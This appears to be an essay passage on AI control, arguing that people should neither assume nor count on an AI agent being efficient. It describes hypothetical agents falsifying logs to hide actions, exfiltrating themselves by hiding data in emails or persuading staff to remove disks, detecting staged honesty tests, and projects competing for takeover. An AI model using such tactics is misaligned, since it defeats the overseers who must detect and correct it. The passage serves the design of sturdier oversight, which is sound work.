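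A small disadvantage may hardly affect who wins a contest. In his signed comments, Christiano imagines two AI projects competing to take over the world, with the more productive one winning. If luck typically makes a project's productivity vary by a factor of two, a project with a 5% handicap still has about a 48% chance of winning. The handicap matters more if luck averages out over a long contest. Christiano's example is about productivity, but a few minor mistakes that people can see could have a similarly small effect.

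In Go, by contrast, people could beat KataGo by steering the game towards an elementary flaw. The Stockfish essay assumes that an AI system's remaining weakness would be as harmless as a failure to solve puzzles. But the system might instead be weak at judging whom to trust, and its opponents could then exploit that repeatedly.

Flaws can also help people before any open conflict begins. Suppose an agent must falsify 30 entries in a computer log to hide what it has done, and each false entry has an independent 5% chance of containing an error that a careful reader would notice. The chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%. But the errors help only if people look for them, and an inspector who reads just three of the false entries has a 14% chance of finding one.

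### Two opposite mistakes

People can go wrong by treating a system as efficient when it isn't. They may assume every strange action has a clever purpose and overlook real errors, as Go players probably did with KataGo. They may also predict the system's behaviour poorly. Anyone who assumed Claude was efficient when it ran Anthropic's office shop would not have expected it to pass up an easy profit on soft drinks. In a conflict, people might give up a defence that would have worked because they believed the agent must already have an answer to it.

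The opposite mistake is to count on a system not being efficient. A company might know that its AI agent is bad at long plans and conclude that nobody needs to guard against an escape plan. But the agent could be good at this plan even if it is bad at most long ones, or a new version could remove the weakness. Known flaws are especially likely to disappear because developers have a reason to fix them, as KataGo's developers did with its weakness to the first ring attack.

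A company can make both mistakes about the same agent. It might approve the agent's bridge design without checking the calculations, because the agent is so capable, and also leave a password in a file it expects the agent never to read. It would be safer to check the design as if the agent could make mistakes and protect the password as if the agent could think of anything the staff can.

### Plans that don't depend on an oversight

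Suppose a company wants to stop an agent from copying itself to outside computers, so it blocks the usual commands for sending files. A person can quickly think of ways round this, such as hiding the data in ordinary emails. A capable agent would turn to a similar workaround, which Arbital calls the "nearest unblocked strategy". If the company then blocks suspicious emails, the agent may find another method, since each new rule works only if the agent can't think of a way round it.

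The company could instead limit the connection's speed. If the agent's program takes up a terabyte and the only outgoing connection carries 10 kilobytes a second, sending the whole program would take more than three years. Knowing about the limit would not help the agent send the data any faster. The agent could still persuade an employee to carry a disk out of the building, so the company would also have to control who could remove equipment.

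Cryptographers have followed a similar rule since the nineteenth century: a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The human who chose his route by rolling a die also met this standard, because his odds did not depend on keeping the method secret.

A plan of this kind is sturdier, but it may not be safe. It can allow for every tactic that people have thought of and still fail against one that nobody has, such as turning transistors into a radio. People also can't always avoid relying on the agent to overlook something. For example, a company may test an agent's honesty by giving it a chance to steal money in a staged situation, which works only if the agent doesn't recognise the test.

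Such a test can still be useful if the company interprets the result carefully. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent is dishonest. A dishonest agent would recognise the test 70% of the time and behave well, and would otherwise steal the money. An honest agent would never steal it. If the agent steals, the company knows it is dishonest. If the agent passes, the chance that it is dishonest falls only to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.5), or about 41%.
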